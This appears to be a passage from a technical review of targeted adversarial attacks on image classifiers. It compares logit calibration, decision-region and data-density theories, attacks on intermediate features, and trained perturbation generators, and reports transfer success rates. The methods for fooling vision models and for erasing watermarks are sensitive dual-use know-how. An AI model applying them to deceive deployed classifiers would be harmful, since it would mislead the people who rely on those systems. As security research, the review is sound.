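Dividing the logits by 5 raises the success rate of cross-entropy by 35 percentage points on the first pair and makes it better than the logit loss. The best divisor, or temperature, depends on the source model and is higher for VGG-16 than for the others. Weng and colleagues do not explain why angle calibration fails on VGG-16. With Inception v3 as the source, no loss function gives a success rate above 3.3%.

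A temperature of 5 also removes the trade-off between easy and difficult targets. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached 91.3% for the second-ranked class and 58.8% for the last-ranked one, compared with 83.7% and 52.4% for the logit loss. Margin calibration reached only 23.0% on the last-ranked class.

### Two meanings of widening the margin

The margin loss and temperature calibration both widen the target class's lead over the other classes, but the margin loss does worse than the logit loss, while temperature calibration does better. This may be because of how temperature changes the cross-entropy gradient, which weights each rival class in proportion to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is that class's logit. If one rival's logit is 5 higher than another's, its weight is 148 times as large at T = 1, 2.7 times at T = 5 and 1.05 times at T = 100.

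At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on the strongest rival, and the direction becomes that of the margin loss. At a very high temperature, all rivals count almost equally. Weng and colleagues show that the direction then becomes nearly that of the logit loss, because the weight vectors of ImageNet's 1,000 classes sum to almost zero. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the logits of several networks nearly always sum to about zero. As expected from this similarity, T = 100 and the logit loss gave close results on the first pair, 72.3% and 71.8%.

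So the margin loss and the logit loss are the two ends of one range, and temperatures in between give the best results on three of the four pairs. Pushing the target above the other classes in general helps an attack, but focusing on the source model's current runner-up seems to hurt transfer, since another model may have a different runner-up. On this reading, a wide margin on the source is mostly a by-product of strong evidence for the target, but optimizing the margin loss can produce a wide margin without such evidence.

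If direction alone explained the results, the margin loss should transfer less well than ordinary cross-entropy, since it lies beyond T = 0.5 on the same range. The preprint's figure for the margin loss, 20% below the logit loss, suggests otherwise. From ResNet-50, the logit loss averaged 48% over three destination models and cross-entropy averaged 26%. The margin loss would therefore average 28% if the 20% means percentage points, or 39% if it means a relative difference, and both are above cross-entropy. In the final version, Zhao and colleagues describe the margin loss as slower than cross-entropy only in the early stage.

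Something besides gradient direction therefore seems to weaken the cross-entropy attack. Momentum that sums raw gradients would have this effect, as would low-precision arithmetic. Repeating the attack with 64-bit numbers and with every gradient scaled to the same length would show how much of the deficit remains.

### Normalised calibration and the best later results

Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tried to remove the need to choose a different calibration for each source model. They noticed that networks differ in how widely their logits spread, and that images differ in how far the top logit rises above the rest. Their method divides the logits by

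C = (z₁ − μ) / (σ · T)

where z₁ is the highest logit, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits for that image, and T is 2 for every source model. After the division, the top logit is always 2σ above the mean.

The improvement over earlier calibrations is small. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over 16 networks. The slightly robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist very small adversarial perturbations.

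| Loss | ResNet-50 | Slightly robust ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 34.8 | 55.7 | 24.2 | 9.2 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 37.3 | 58.8 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| Margin calibration | 37.1 | 58.5 | 25.4 | 9.5 |
| Normalised calibration | 37.8 | 60.6 | 26.1 | 9.4 |

These averages overstate transfer because the 16 networks include the source, where the attack nearly always succeeds. When Inception v3 is the source, excluding it lowers the average for the logit loss from 9.2% to about 3%.

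The new loss also improves most other attacks. Replacing the logit loss with it in Clean Feature Mixup, which blends in activations from unaltered images, raised the average success rate from 58.2% to 62.4% with ResNet-50 as the source. The new loss slightly lowered the success rate of an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values.

Weng and colleagues got their best results by adding a new form of feature mixing, which first removes the strongest component of the clean activations. The table shows how transfer from ResNet-50 improved as they refined the attack, again after 300 steps with a budget of 16.

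| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss with the standard additions | 72.3 | 62.5 | 9.2 |
| With a revised form of random resizing | 81.3 | 65.4 | 30.7 |
| With Clean Feature Mixup | 90.3 | 84.7 | 65.5 |
| With the new feature mixing instead | 90.6 | 87.1 | 66.4 |
| With normalised calibration as well | 95.9 | 91.0 | 72.5 |

On Inception v3, the revised resizing and Clean Feature Mixup together add 56 percentage points, and the change of loss adds 6. These gains depend on the order of the changes, because a loss introduced last has less room to help. The first row also already includes the benefit of replacing cross-entropy. Still, with a better loss alone, attacks mostly fail to transfer to a difficult model. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) similarly describes the transfer of two refinements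 of logit-based attacks, one of them Po+Trip, as limited without feature mixing.

A second round of optimisation can also make up for a poor choice of loss. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), examples made with cross-entropy on DenseNet-121 transferred to VGG-16 11.3% of the time, which rose to 50.3% after a second round on DenseNet-121's internal features. Zhao and colleagues got 38.7% on the same pair with 300 steps of the logit loss alone.

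Even the full combination from the 2024 paper transfers poorly to some architectures. With ResNet-50 as the source model, LeViT, a transformer-based network with convolutional layers, assigned the target class to 52.4% of the images. ViT, which splits the image into patches and has a very different structure from ResNet-50, did so for only 4.5%.

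## Maps of decision regions and arguments from data density

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, separated by decision boundaries. Katzir and Elovici claim that transfer depends solely on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. That is nearly true by definition, because an example transfers when it lands on the right side of the destination model's boundaries. It explains why targeted examples transfer less often only if models agree more closely on the boundary around the true class than on the boundaries around a chosen target class.

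### Slices through image space

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Liu and colleagues drew flat slices through it instead. They took one photograph x, of an anemone fish, and two perpendicular directions of unit length, δ₁ and δ₂. Each point (u, v) on the slice then stands for the image

x + u·δ₁ + v·δ₂

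with the photograph itself at the origin. For each of their five networks, they coloured every point by the class that the network predicted.

In the first set of maps, δ₁ was VGG-16's gradient and δ₂ was random. Moving horizontally therefore imitates a one-step untargeted attack on VGG-16, and moving vertically imitates adding noise.

In all five maps, the true class fills a closed area around the photograph, and the five outlines nearly coincide. The area is narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, even when moving backward along the gradient, which at first makes the true class more probable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to curvature, since the gradient at the photograph is less accurate farther away. VGG-16's area has a small hole that the other four lack. An image in that hole differs only slightly from the photograph and fools VGG-16, but it does not transfer.

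Outside the outline, the networks' labels match less often. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first misclassify the image as "orange". Farther out, the labels differ even among the ResNets. A similar pattern appears across the 100 test images. When untargeted examples from VGG-16 fooled both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the two gave the same wrong label 40% of the time, compared with 13% for ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

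The ResNet-50 map contains nine classes, the VGG-16 and ResNet-152 maps contain ten each, and the ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet maps contain 21 each. Each map therefore lacks at least 979 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and no attack confined to this slice could reach the missing ones. This helps explain why one-step targeted attacks usually fail even on the source model.

For a second slice, the researchers computed one targeted example using the four networks other than ResNet-101. δ₁ was the direction from the photograph to that example, and δ₂ was again random. The target regions of the four source networks lined up well. ResNet-101 also had a target region, with almost the same centre but a much smaller area.

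### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, with the highest values between ResNets. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the networks' gradients are probably slightly more aligned than chance would give. However, neighbouring pixels are not independent, which could raise the chance level for real gradients.

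Untargeted attacks transfer despite these small cosines, so the cosines alone do not explain why targeted attacks fail to transfer. A single large step along the source model's gradient fooled the other networks on 82% of images on average.

A large budget probably makes up for the poor alignment. If the loss were linear, a perturbation k times as long as the destination model's own gradient attack needs would succeed whenever the cosine between the two models' gradients was at least 1/k. A root mean square change of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled each source network. The large step was 15 to 19 times that size, so a cosine of 0.05 to 0.07 would be enough. The measured cosines are somewhat lower, but the smallest change that works may be below 1.2, and the linear approximation is rough at this distance. Comparing targeted and non-targeted attacks would require the cosines between gradients towards a target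 class, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

### The argument from class regions

On the destination model, an untargeted example only has to leave the true class's region, while a targeted one has to enter the target's region. The argument that this difference produces the gap has three premises:

1. Near a natural image, the source and destination models have almost the same boundary around the true class.
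2. Many directions lead out of the true class's region, but few lead into the target's region within the budget.
3. Beyond the shared boundary, the two models arrange the other classes differently.

An untargeted attack then only has to go far enough past a boundary that both models share, while a targeted attack has to find a direction that leads to the target class in both models and stop at a distance where both predict it.

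Suppose that on some slice both models stop predicting the true class 5 units from the photograph. The source model predicts "school bus" at angles from 20° to 40°, starting 6 units out. The destination model predicts it from 35° to 50°, starting 9 units out. An attack that moves 8 units at 30° succeeds on the source model and causes an error on the destination model, but it misses the destination model's "school bus" region. An 8-unit move at 38° would point toward both models' "school bus" regions but stop one unit short of the destination model's.

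The best measurements of the shared boundary come from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who averaged over whole test sets instead of drawing one image. They used MNIST digits and DREBIN, a collection of Android software for malware detection, and trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on each. From every test input x, they moved in a direction d until the prediction changed:

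m(f, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + ε·d) ≠ f(x)

If m(f, x) is the distance from input x to model f's decision boundary in a given direction, the distance between two models' boundaries in that direction is |m(f₁, x) − m(f₂, x)|. The directions tested were towards the nearest input of another class, towards an adversarial example and towards a random input. For most pairs of models and directions, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. Between two neural networks on MNIST, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the boundaries was 0.32 units. The attack could move the input 5 units, easily enough to cross both boundaries.

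The same experiments support the idea that many directions lead out of a decision region. For two fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the source model, about 25 of which also fooled the destination. Random combinations of them fooled the destination 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the counts fell to 15 and 2, though random combinations still fooled the destination 63% of the time. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that boundaries lie close to images within large, continuous subspaces. They also found that the training method affects boundary distance and curvature much more than the architecture does.

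Tramèr and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, so they did not count the directions that lead to a chosen class. In malware detection, which has only two classes, leaving one region means entering the other.

Theory also gives some reason to expect that one perturbation can fool two models. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) considers data produced by a generative model and two classifiers that disagree with probability at most δ. If no class is too common, most inputs have a small perturbation that fools both classifiers, and the guarantee is weaker than for one classifier by only 2δ. *TRS* gives a related result for accurate two-class models if the attack does not shift the data too far. The 2018 theorem establishes that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one model will find it or that both models will make the same mistake. Tramèr and colleagues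 built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so low error and vulnerability to attack do not guarantee transfer.

Other attacks have also had to account for target regions that differ between models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the destination model's predicted label, along with guidance from a source model. It starts with a real picture of the target class, so the initial direction leads to that class in both models if both classify the picture correctly. Later directions may still reach the class in the destination model but miss it in the source model. The attack therefore uses a substitute target for the source model, based on the region that lies in the current direction.

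### The limits of one photograph

The maps by Liu and colleagues illustrate the class-region argument, but they can't establish how often it holds. They cover one photograph and two directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A different random direction could reveal other classes, and the region around a different photograph could have a less regular outline.

The label counts include only the classes that appear in the slice, and the missing classes can be reached from the photograph in other directions. When Liu and colleagues ran a full targeted attack at their usual perturbation size, it reached the target on the source network for all 100 images. The low counts therefore show that a targeted attack needs a carefully chosen direction, not that most classes are out of reach.

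ResNet-101's target region may also look small because of how the researchers chose the slice. They picked its direction because it worked on the other four networks, so a network left out of that choice would tend to look worse. Overfitting to the source models would produce the same picture even if ResNet-101's target region were as large as theirs in the full space. A useful control would be a slice for a targeted example made from a single source network, since those examples almost never transferred.

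Later attacks rule out the strongest version of the argument, that two models' target regions hardly overlap within the budget. When Weng, Luo and Li used their best attack to craft adversarial images on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 assigned 95.9% of them to the target class. So for nearly all the images tested, some point within the budget lies in DenseNet-121's target region, and usually in ResNet-50's as well. The difficulty is finding such a point with access to only one model.

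### Agreement where training data are dense

One proposal is to look for transferable targeted examples where the target class has many training samples. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes an earlier finding that adversarial examples from low-density regions are more likely to transfer. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) proposes that moving an image out of its own class's distribution helps an untargeted attack, while moving it into the target class's distribution helps a targeted one.

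Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, developed the second idea into a theory and an attack. They define the local sample density of class j around a training sample x₀ as

ρ = (number of class-j training samples within distance r of x₀) / (volume of a ball of radius r)

They first trained three small networks on 200 points drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions in the plane. The networks' outputs differed least where a class had many points. The experiment also suggests why low-density regions can help untargeted attacks. A stray training point from one class creates a small pit in the other class's decision region. If several networks learn the same stray point, they may share the pit, and an attack can push nearby points into it.

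Their main theorem compares two networks on new inputs of class j that fall inside the ball. Let n be the number of class-j training samples in the ball, and let Δ be the largest difference, over the K classes, between the two networks' average softmax probabilities there. The theorem assumes that the networks' average probabilities on the n training samples differ by at most γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

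Δ ≤ 8C·√(K/n)·log²(√(2n)/b) + 6·√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)) + γ

where C and b are constants that depend on the networks. For a ball of fixed size, n grows with the density, so the bound tightens as the density rises.

This result is weaker than the attack requires. The theorem extends agreement on the training samples to new samples of the same class. It does not cover a cat photograph perturbed towards "school bus", because that image is not a sample from the school-bus class. The theorem also bounds the difference between two averages, and networks with equal averages can still disagree about individual images.

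The guarantee is also weak for photographs. With 1,000 classes and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, unless the ball contains at least 191 training images of the class. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, spread through a very high-dimensional space. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens as the dimension rises, but argue that dense regions should still show more agreement than sparse ones.

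### Easy samples as a substitute for density

Density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Gao and colleagues look for "easy" samples, on which a classifier has a low loss and a small loss gradient. They argue that training fits dense regions first, so easy samples are likely to lie in those regions if training stops early.

A second theorem supports this step by bounding the excess loss in a ball, meaning the average loss there minus the lowest achievable value:

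(excess loss after the step) ≤ (1 − 2τ/t) · (excess loss before it) + remainder

Here t is the step number and τ rises with density. The theorem assumes that losses are smooth and that gradients have length at most G. It also assumes that the excess loss is at most 1/(2μ) times the squared length of the ball's average gradient, and that each sample's gradient has some alignment, measured by β, with that average.

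The bound does not guarantee any progress. The excess loss is at most G²/(2μ), and τ and β are at most 1, so the first term removes at most G²/(μt) per step. The theorem's limit on the number of steps makes the remainder in the proof at least G²/(βμt), which is no smaller. The link between easy samples and density therefore rests on the experiment with points in the plane, where it held.

The attack selects images of the target class that rank among the lowest in both loss and gradient length, and averages the source model's outputs for them. This average is the anchor aₜ. The attack then changes the image to lower

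‖f(x′) − aₜ‖²

where f is the source model's output vector.

Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures and three standard attacks, for 18 comparisons. The screened anchors beat cross-entropy every time, but by only 0.02 to 0.86 percentage points, averaging 0.3. They beat randomly chosen anchors by 1.0 to 3.0 points, averaging 1.5. The second comparison is the better test because both sets of anchors use the same squared loss.

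Even so, the experiment does not isolate the effect of density. The source model assigns a low-loss image to the target class with high confidence, so matching that image's output is harder than matching a random image's. The gain could therefore come from a larger logit margin for the target class. All the targeted transfer rates were also low, between 10% and 20%, when assigning every image to a random wrong class would give 11%.

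The gains on ImageNet were larger. Gao and colleagues trained one generator to produce perturbations towards any of ten target classes, again using easy samples as anchors. With ResNet-50 as the source, its targeted transfer rate averaged 51.8% over seven other networks, compared with 43.1% for the best earlier generator and 35.4% for 300 steps of the logit loss. Across four source models, it beat the earlier generator by 3 to 9 percentage points. But it also had a different design and a separate pretraining stage for its class codes, and removing that stage made the generator significantly weaker. Screening the anchors helped too, though they show this gain only in a plot.

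They also checked whether the generated perturbations moved images into denser parts of the target class. They scaled the densities so that the highest was 1. Of 450 test images, 268 were above 0.5 before the attack and 283 were above it afterwards. The shift is in the predicted direction but very small for an attack that succeeds about half the time. More than half the photographs already had a high target-class density by this measure, although they showed something other than the target class. Density in pixel space may therefore be a poor indicator of what networks agree on.

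### A remedy, and what would make it a prediction

Gao and colleagues cite the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer from earlier work without deriving it. Their theory offers a way to narrow the gap. To predict the gap, the theory would need two further claims, neither of which follows from its theorem on agreement in dense regions: that most adversarial images stay in sparse regions where models assign different labels, and that none of those labels is the true class.

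*Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (Qi, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, repeats the two theorems and the CIFAR-10 results, so it is not an independent test. It adds a way of mixing training images to make the attack transfer better between models trained on different data, and uses the attacks to erase or alter invisible watermarks.

Other work explains transfer by visible evidence of the target class instead of the density of training samples. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) observes that attacks with very high transfer rates typically add strong visual features of the target. If an image clearly shows the target object, two accurate classifiers should both recognise it. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) makes a similar argument using an ideal classifier's margin for the target class, measured in probabilities instead of logits. The paper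 assumes that real classifiers stay close to the ideal one on average, so a larger ideal margin makes a particular model less likely to disagree. It also assumes without proof that adding content more closely related to the target never reduces that margin.

Unlike the density theorem, this version applies to the adversarial image itself. It may also explain why targeted examples transfer less often, since a small perturbation can hide the evidence for the true class more easily than it can add a convincing school bus. But if an image transfers because it visibly contains the target object, the classifier is not clearly making a mistake.

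## Attacks on intermediate features and trained perturbation generators

Gao and colleagues used real pictures of the target class to choose the output that an attack should imitate. Other researchers have used such pictures more heavily. Some train small classifiers to recognise the target class from a network's intermediate activations, and others train a separate network, called a generator, to produce the perturbations. In 2020 and 2021 these attacks reached much higher targeted transfer rates than iterative attacks of 10 or 20 steps. But they used more information about the target class, so those comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the data.

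### Small classifiers on a network's inner layers

The feature-distribution attack of Inkawhich and colleagues uses the source model's intermediate activations instead of its logits. The rationale is that the last layers process class information in ways specific to one network, while earlier layers hold features that other networks also compute.

For a chosen layer and target class, the researchers train a small classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units, using labelled ImageNet pictures. It takes the layer's activations h(x) and outputs g(h(x)), the probability that the picture x belongs to the target class and not to any other. The source model's weights stay fixed. The attack then changes the image to lower

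−log g(h(x′)) − η · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

The first term rewards activations that resemble those of the target class. The second term, which the plain version of the attack omits, rewards any large change from the clean activations.

The table compares both versions with a momentum attack on the source model's output. All three attacks used ten steps, a budget of 16 and random target classes. Each cell gives the percentage of images that the destination model misclassified, followed by the percentage it assigned to the target class.

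| Source → destination | Momentum, output layer | Feature distribution, first term only | Feature distribution, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG19 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 81.2 / 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 45.5 / 2.2 | 64.3 / 18.1 | 81.7 / 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 82.6 / 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG19 | 46.7 / 1.3 | 54.6 / 6.9 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

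Adding the second term roughly doubled the targeted transfer rate, although its weight η was only 0.000001. The attack uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so such a small term can have little effect while the first term has a sizeable gradient. The second term could determine the sign once the small classifier gives the target class a probability near 1, because the first term's gradient then nearly vanishes. If so, part of the gain came from continuing to update the perturbation after the attack had succeeded on the small classifier.

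### Success by layer depth

Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the attack at up to 14 depths in each source model, with ten target classes. For each source model, the same layer worked best against both destination models. In DenseNet-121, that layer was at the end of the third of four blocks and gave an average targeted transfer rate of 34%. In ResNet-50, it was near the end of the third of four groups of layers and gave 18%. The best layer of VGG19 gave only 2.3%.

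Attacks on early layers caused many errors on the destination model but seldom produced the target class. Their effect grew as it passed through the later layers, but not towards any particular class. Attacks on the last layers moved the source model's final activations strongly towards the target class but often had much less effect on the destination model's. Perturbations from the best layers raised the target class's probability at nearly every depth of both models.

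The researchers think that the best layer marks the point where features stop being specific to the task and become specific to the model. To check this, they compared the small classifiers' outputs with the source model's own output. Agreement rose sharply just after the best layer, as this account predicts. They also counted how many more tiny steps it took to make a layer's activations look like another class than to make them look more strongly like their own. By this measure, VGG19 separated the classes much less than the other two networks, which may explain why it was such a poor source. These correlations are only suggestive because they come from just three networks.

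The layers that worked best for targeted attacks also worked well for untargeted ones. At a budget of 8, the best untargeted version caused errors on 79% of images on average, 27 percentage points more than the best attack on the output layer. Model-specific final layers therefore limit both kinds of transfer, though the loss matters more for targeted attacks because they succeed less often to begin with.

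A later version attacks several layers at once and adds the source model's ordinary cross-entropy. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, it lowers

Σ λ_l · ( L_l(x′) + γ · J(x′, t) )

where L_l is the single-layer loss at layer l, the weights λ_l sum to one, and γ sets the weight of the cross-entropy. An example then has to resemble the target class at several depths, including the output.

### Training a network to make the perturbations

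Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train one generator for each combination of source model and target class. The training data are 50,000 ordinary pictures and 1,300 pictures of the target class. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary pictures and make an altered copy of each by rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
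2. Pass the originals and copies through the generator, blur its output slightly, and clip the result to within the perturbation budget of its input.
3. Feed the perturbed pictures and a batch of real target-class pictures to the source model, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Adjust the generator's weights to make the source model's outputs for the two groups more alike.

After training, the generator perturbs a new picture in a single pass, with no further gradient steps.

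The global term of the loss compares probabilities. Let pᵢ be the softmax of the source model's output for the i-th perturbed picture and qᵢ the softmax for the i-th target-class picture. With N pictures in a batch, the term is

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) ]

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ) is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. A second copy of this term does the same for the altered pictures.

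The neighbourhood term compares the similarities among perturbed pictures with those among real pictures of the target class. For perturbed pictures, it takes the cosine similarity between the outputs for original i and altered copy j. For the target class, it does the same with real pictures i and j. A softmax turns each row of similarities into probabilities, and the term adds the KL divergences between the two sets of rows in both directions. This pushes the perturbed pictures to vary among themselves as real pictures of the target class do. The constraint is probably gentle, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no probability in a row can be more than about 7.4 times another.

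Naseer and colleagues' claim that the method is independent of class boundaries is only partly true of their main experiments, where the source model is an ordinary ImageNet classifier that outputs 1,000 logits. The global term then resembles cross-entropy, with probabilities from real pictures in place of a single correct label. A better test used a source model trained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures. The generator still transferred better than two earlier generators that relied on a trained classifier.

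The next table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, for ten target classes at a budget of 16. The earlier generator, CDA, learned only from the source model's classification loss.

| Attack | VGG19 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution, one layer | 3.0 | 34.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| Feature distribution, several layers | 6.0 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 32.1 |
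| Earlier generator (CDA) | 17.8 | 53.7 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 48.3 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 79.0 |

Success varied widely between target classes. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the generator for "hippopotamus" succeeded 94.9% of the time and the one for "grey owl" 56.7%. With 100 target classes instead of ten, the average success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 77.5%, so the ten classes were not unusually easy.

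### Adding a trained critic

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2023) combines a generator with a classifier of intermediate features. It keeps the global term and adds a small convolutional network, the feature discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the source model's activations for real target-class pictures from those for perturbed ones. The generator is trained against it, to produce perturbed pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. During training, the method also deletes random squares of the perturbation, so that the generator has to spread the target's features over the whole picture.

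From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, this generator had a targeted transfer rate of 95.1%, compared with 41.2% for the generator of Naseer and colleagues. It was the best attack on 14 of the 18 pairs of different networks. In tests on three of those pairs, adding the feature discriminator to the global term clearly improved results, and deleting squares improved them further.

The 95.1% rate depends heavily on the pictures under attack. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, the rate for the same two networks dropped to 39.1%, while the older generator scored 42.5%. The rate for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell much less, from 90.5% to 81.0%. The target-class pictures were photographs in every case, so the large gain from VGG-19 can't come only from a better description of the target class.

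The experiments also covered only three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. These seem fairly hard to target. When Naseer and colleagues transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, these three classes averaged 68%, against 79% for all ten classes. But three classes are too few to estimate an average over ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training of the destination model lowered success only a little, but they don't specify how strong that training was, which can make a large difference. When Naseer and colleagues tested their generator on three ResNet-50 networks trained against progressively stronger perturbations, its success rate fell from 45.4% to 4.6% and then to 0.6%.

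### Against longer iterative attacks

Early comparisons tested generators and feature attacks against iterative attacks that ran for too few steps. The momentum attack in the first table of this section, for example, ran for ten steps without random resizing. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached 2.9%, while the feature-distribution attack reached 24.3%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of loss functions, plain cross-entropy with random resizing reached 26.9% on the same pair after 20 steps, with no extra classifiers. The test images differ, but the feature attack's apparent advantage could come largely from the weak baseline.

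Zhao and colleagues then compared the generator of Naseer and colleagues with 300 steps of the logit loss, using the same ten target classes. Both attacks used the same source models, either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths. Each cell gives the targeted transfer rate in percent, first for the generator and then for the logit loss.

| Budget | Source | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
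| 16 | ResNet-50 | 79.6 / 75.9 | 78.6 / 72.5 |
| 16 | Four ResNets | 92.9 / 99.4 | 89.6 / 97.7 |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | 37.5 / 44.5 | 46.7 / 46.8 |
| 8 | Four ResNets | 63.2 / 92.6 | 66.2 / 87.0 |

With one source model and the usual budget, the generator leads by 4 to 6 percentage points. With four source models it falls behind, and at half the budget it falls far behind. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generator already learns good target features from its training images, so extra source models add less. They attribute its weaker results at the smaller budget to its reliance on visible patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations. The generators would also be at a disadvantage if they were trained for a budget of 16 and their perturbations were then clipped to 8.

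Zhao and colleagues could compare the logit loss only with the multi-layer feature attack's published results on unbounded images, which start from random noise and may change without limit, because no code for the attack was available at the time. After 200 steps on ResNet-50, the feature attack produced the target class on DenseNet-121 for 65.8% of images and on VGG-16 for 48.1%, compared with 84.1% and 74.2% for the logit loss. Even cross-entropy did slightly better than the feature attack. The test is weak evidence of how the attacks would rank on ordinary adversarial examples, because they did not have to overcome the content of a clean image or stay within a perturbation budget.

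The comparison with the generator also left out Inception v3, the hardest destination in most of these studies. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* includes it, using the generators that Naseer and colleagues released for ResNet-50. At a budget of 16, the generators reached 39.8% on Inception v3, while the best of four improved iterative attacks reached 24.4%. The generators therefore outperformed iterative attacks of that kind on a difficult destination, though the two approaches were about equal on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. Weng, Luo and Li's combination of feature mixing and a calibrated loss later reached 72.5% from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, but with random target classes instead of these ten.

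### What the target-class pictures contribute

An iterative attack with the logit loss relies only on what the source model learned about the target class in training. It still achieves high targeted transfer, so a separate collection of target-class images isn't necessary. The benefit of such images to a generator is harder to determine because Naseer and colleagues changed several things at once.

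Their two baseline generators had the same architecture but used no target-class pictures. In the test on all ImageNet source classes, the baselines reached success rates of 71.7% and 73.6% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the new generator reached 81.6%. Most of the success with this source model was therefore possible without the pictures. From VGG19 to DenseNet-121, however, the baselines reached only about 16%, and the new generator reached 45.8%.

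The altered copies account for part of these gains. The new generator's average rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 was 63.5% without them and 78.8% with them. That 15-point difference is larger than the new generator's advantage on DenseNet-121, though the models attacked are different. But the pictures probably matter too. Naseer and colleagues also attacked a VGG-16 trained on artificially stylised images, which is harder to attack. Replacing the earlier classification losses with the global term more than doubled the transfer rate to that model, before they added the altered copies.

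This generator depends much less on the ordinary pictures than on the target-class ones. Naseer and colleagues trained a version on paintings and tested it on photographs. It did slightly better than the version trained on photographs when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (84.8% against 81.6%), and equally well when transferring from VGG19.

Generator training may also help for a reason unrelated to target-class data. An iterative attack fits each perturbation to one image, whereas a generator uses one set of weights for 50,000 images, so it has less opportunity to exploit a chance interaction between one image and one source model. Wei and colleagues found that perturbations that work on many images also tend to transfer between networks, which fits this explanation.

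An experiment could separate the two effects by training the same generator with the same altered copies, once with real target-class pictures and once with only the logit loss. The reverse experiment would give the pictures to an iterative attack. Gao and colleagues came close to this on CIFAR-10, where an attack that aimed at the average output for selected target-class pictures beat cross-entropy by only 0.3 percentage points.

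The feature-distribution attack needs a separate classifier for each target class and layer, and Naseer and colleagues' generator needs a full training run for each target class. One generator can serve several classes, but the available result shows a lower success rate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* trained an older design of this kind for ten classes and measured a 67.5% targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 79.5% for the single-class generators.

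### Fine-tuning an example in feature space

Intermediate features can improve targeted transfer without any images of the target class. Feature-space fine-tuning takes a finished adversarial example and improves it with a few extra steps on one of the source model's middle layers. For DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses the end of the third block, close to where Inkawhich and colleagues found their best layers.

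The method first works out which activations matter for the target class. It hides random patches of the adversarial image, computes the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the layer's activations, and averages the gradients over many such copies. This gives a weight for every activation. It does the same for the true class on the clean image and combines the two:

w = w_target − 0.2 · w_true

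The fine-tuning steps then change the image, within the original budget, to raise the weighted sum of the activations. Averaging over masked copies is meant to remove details that matter only to the source model.

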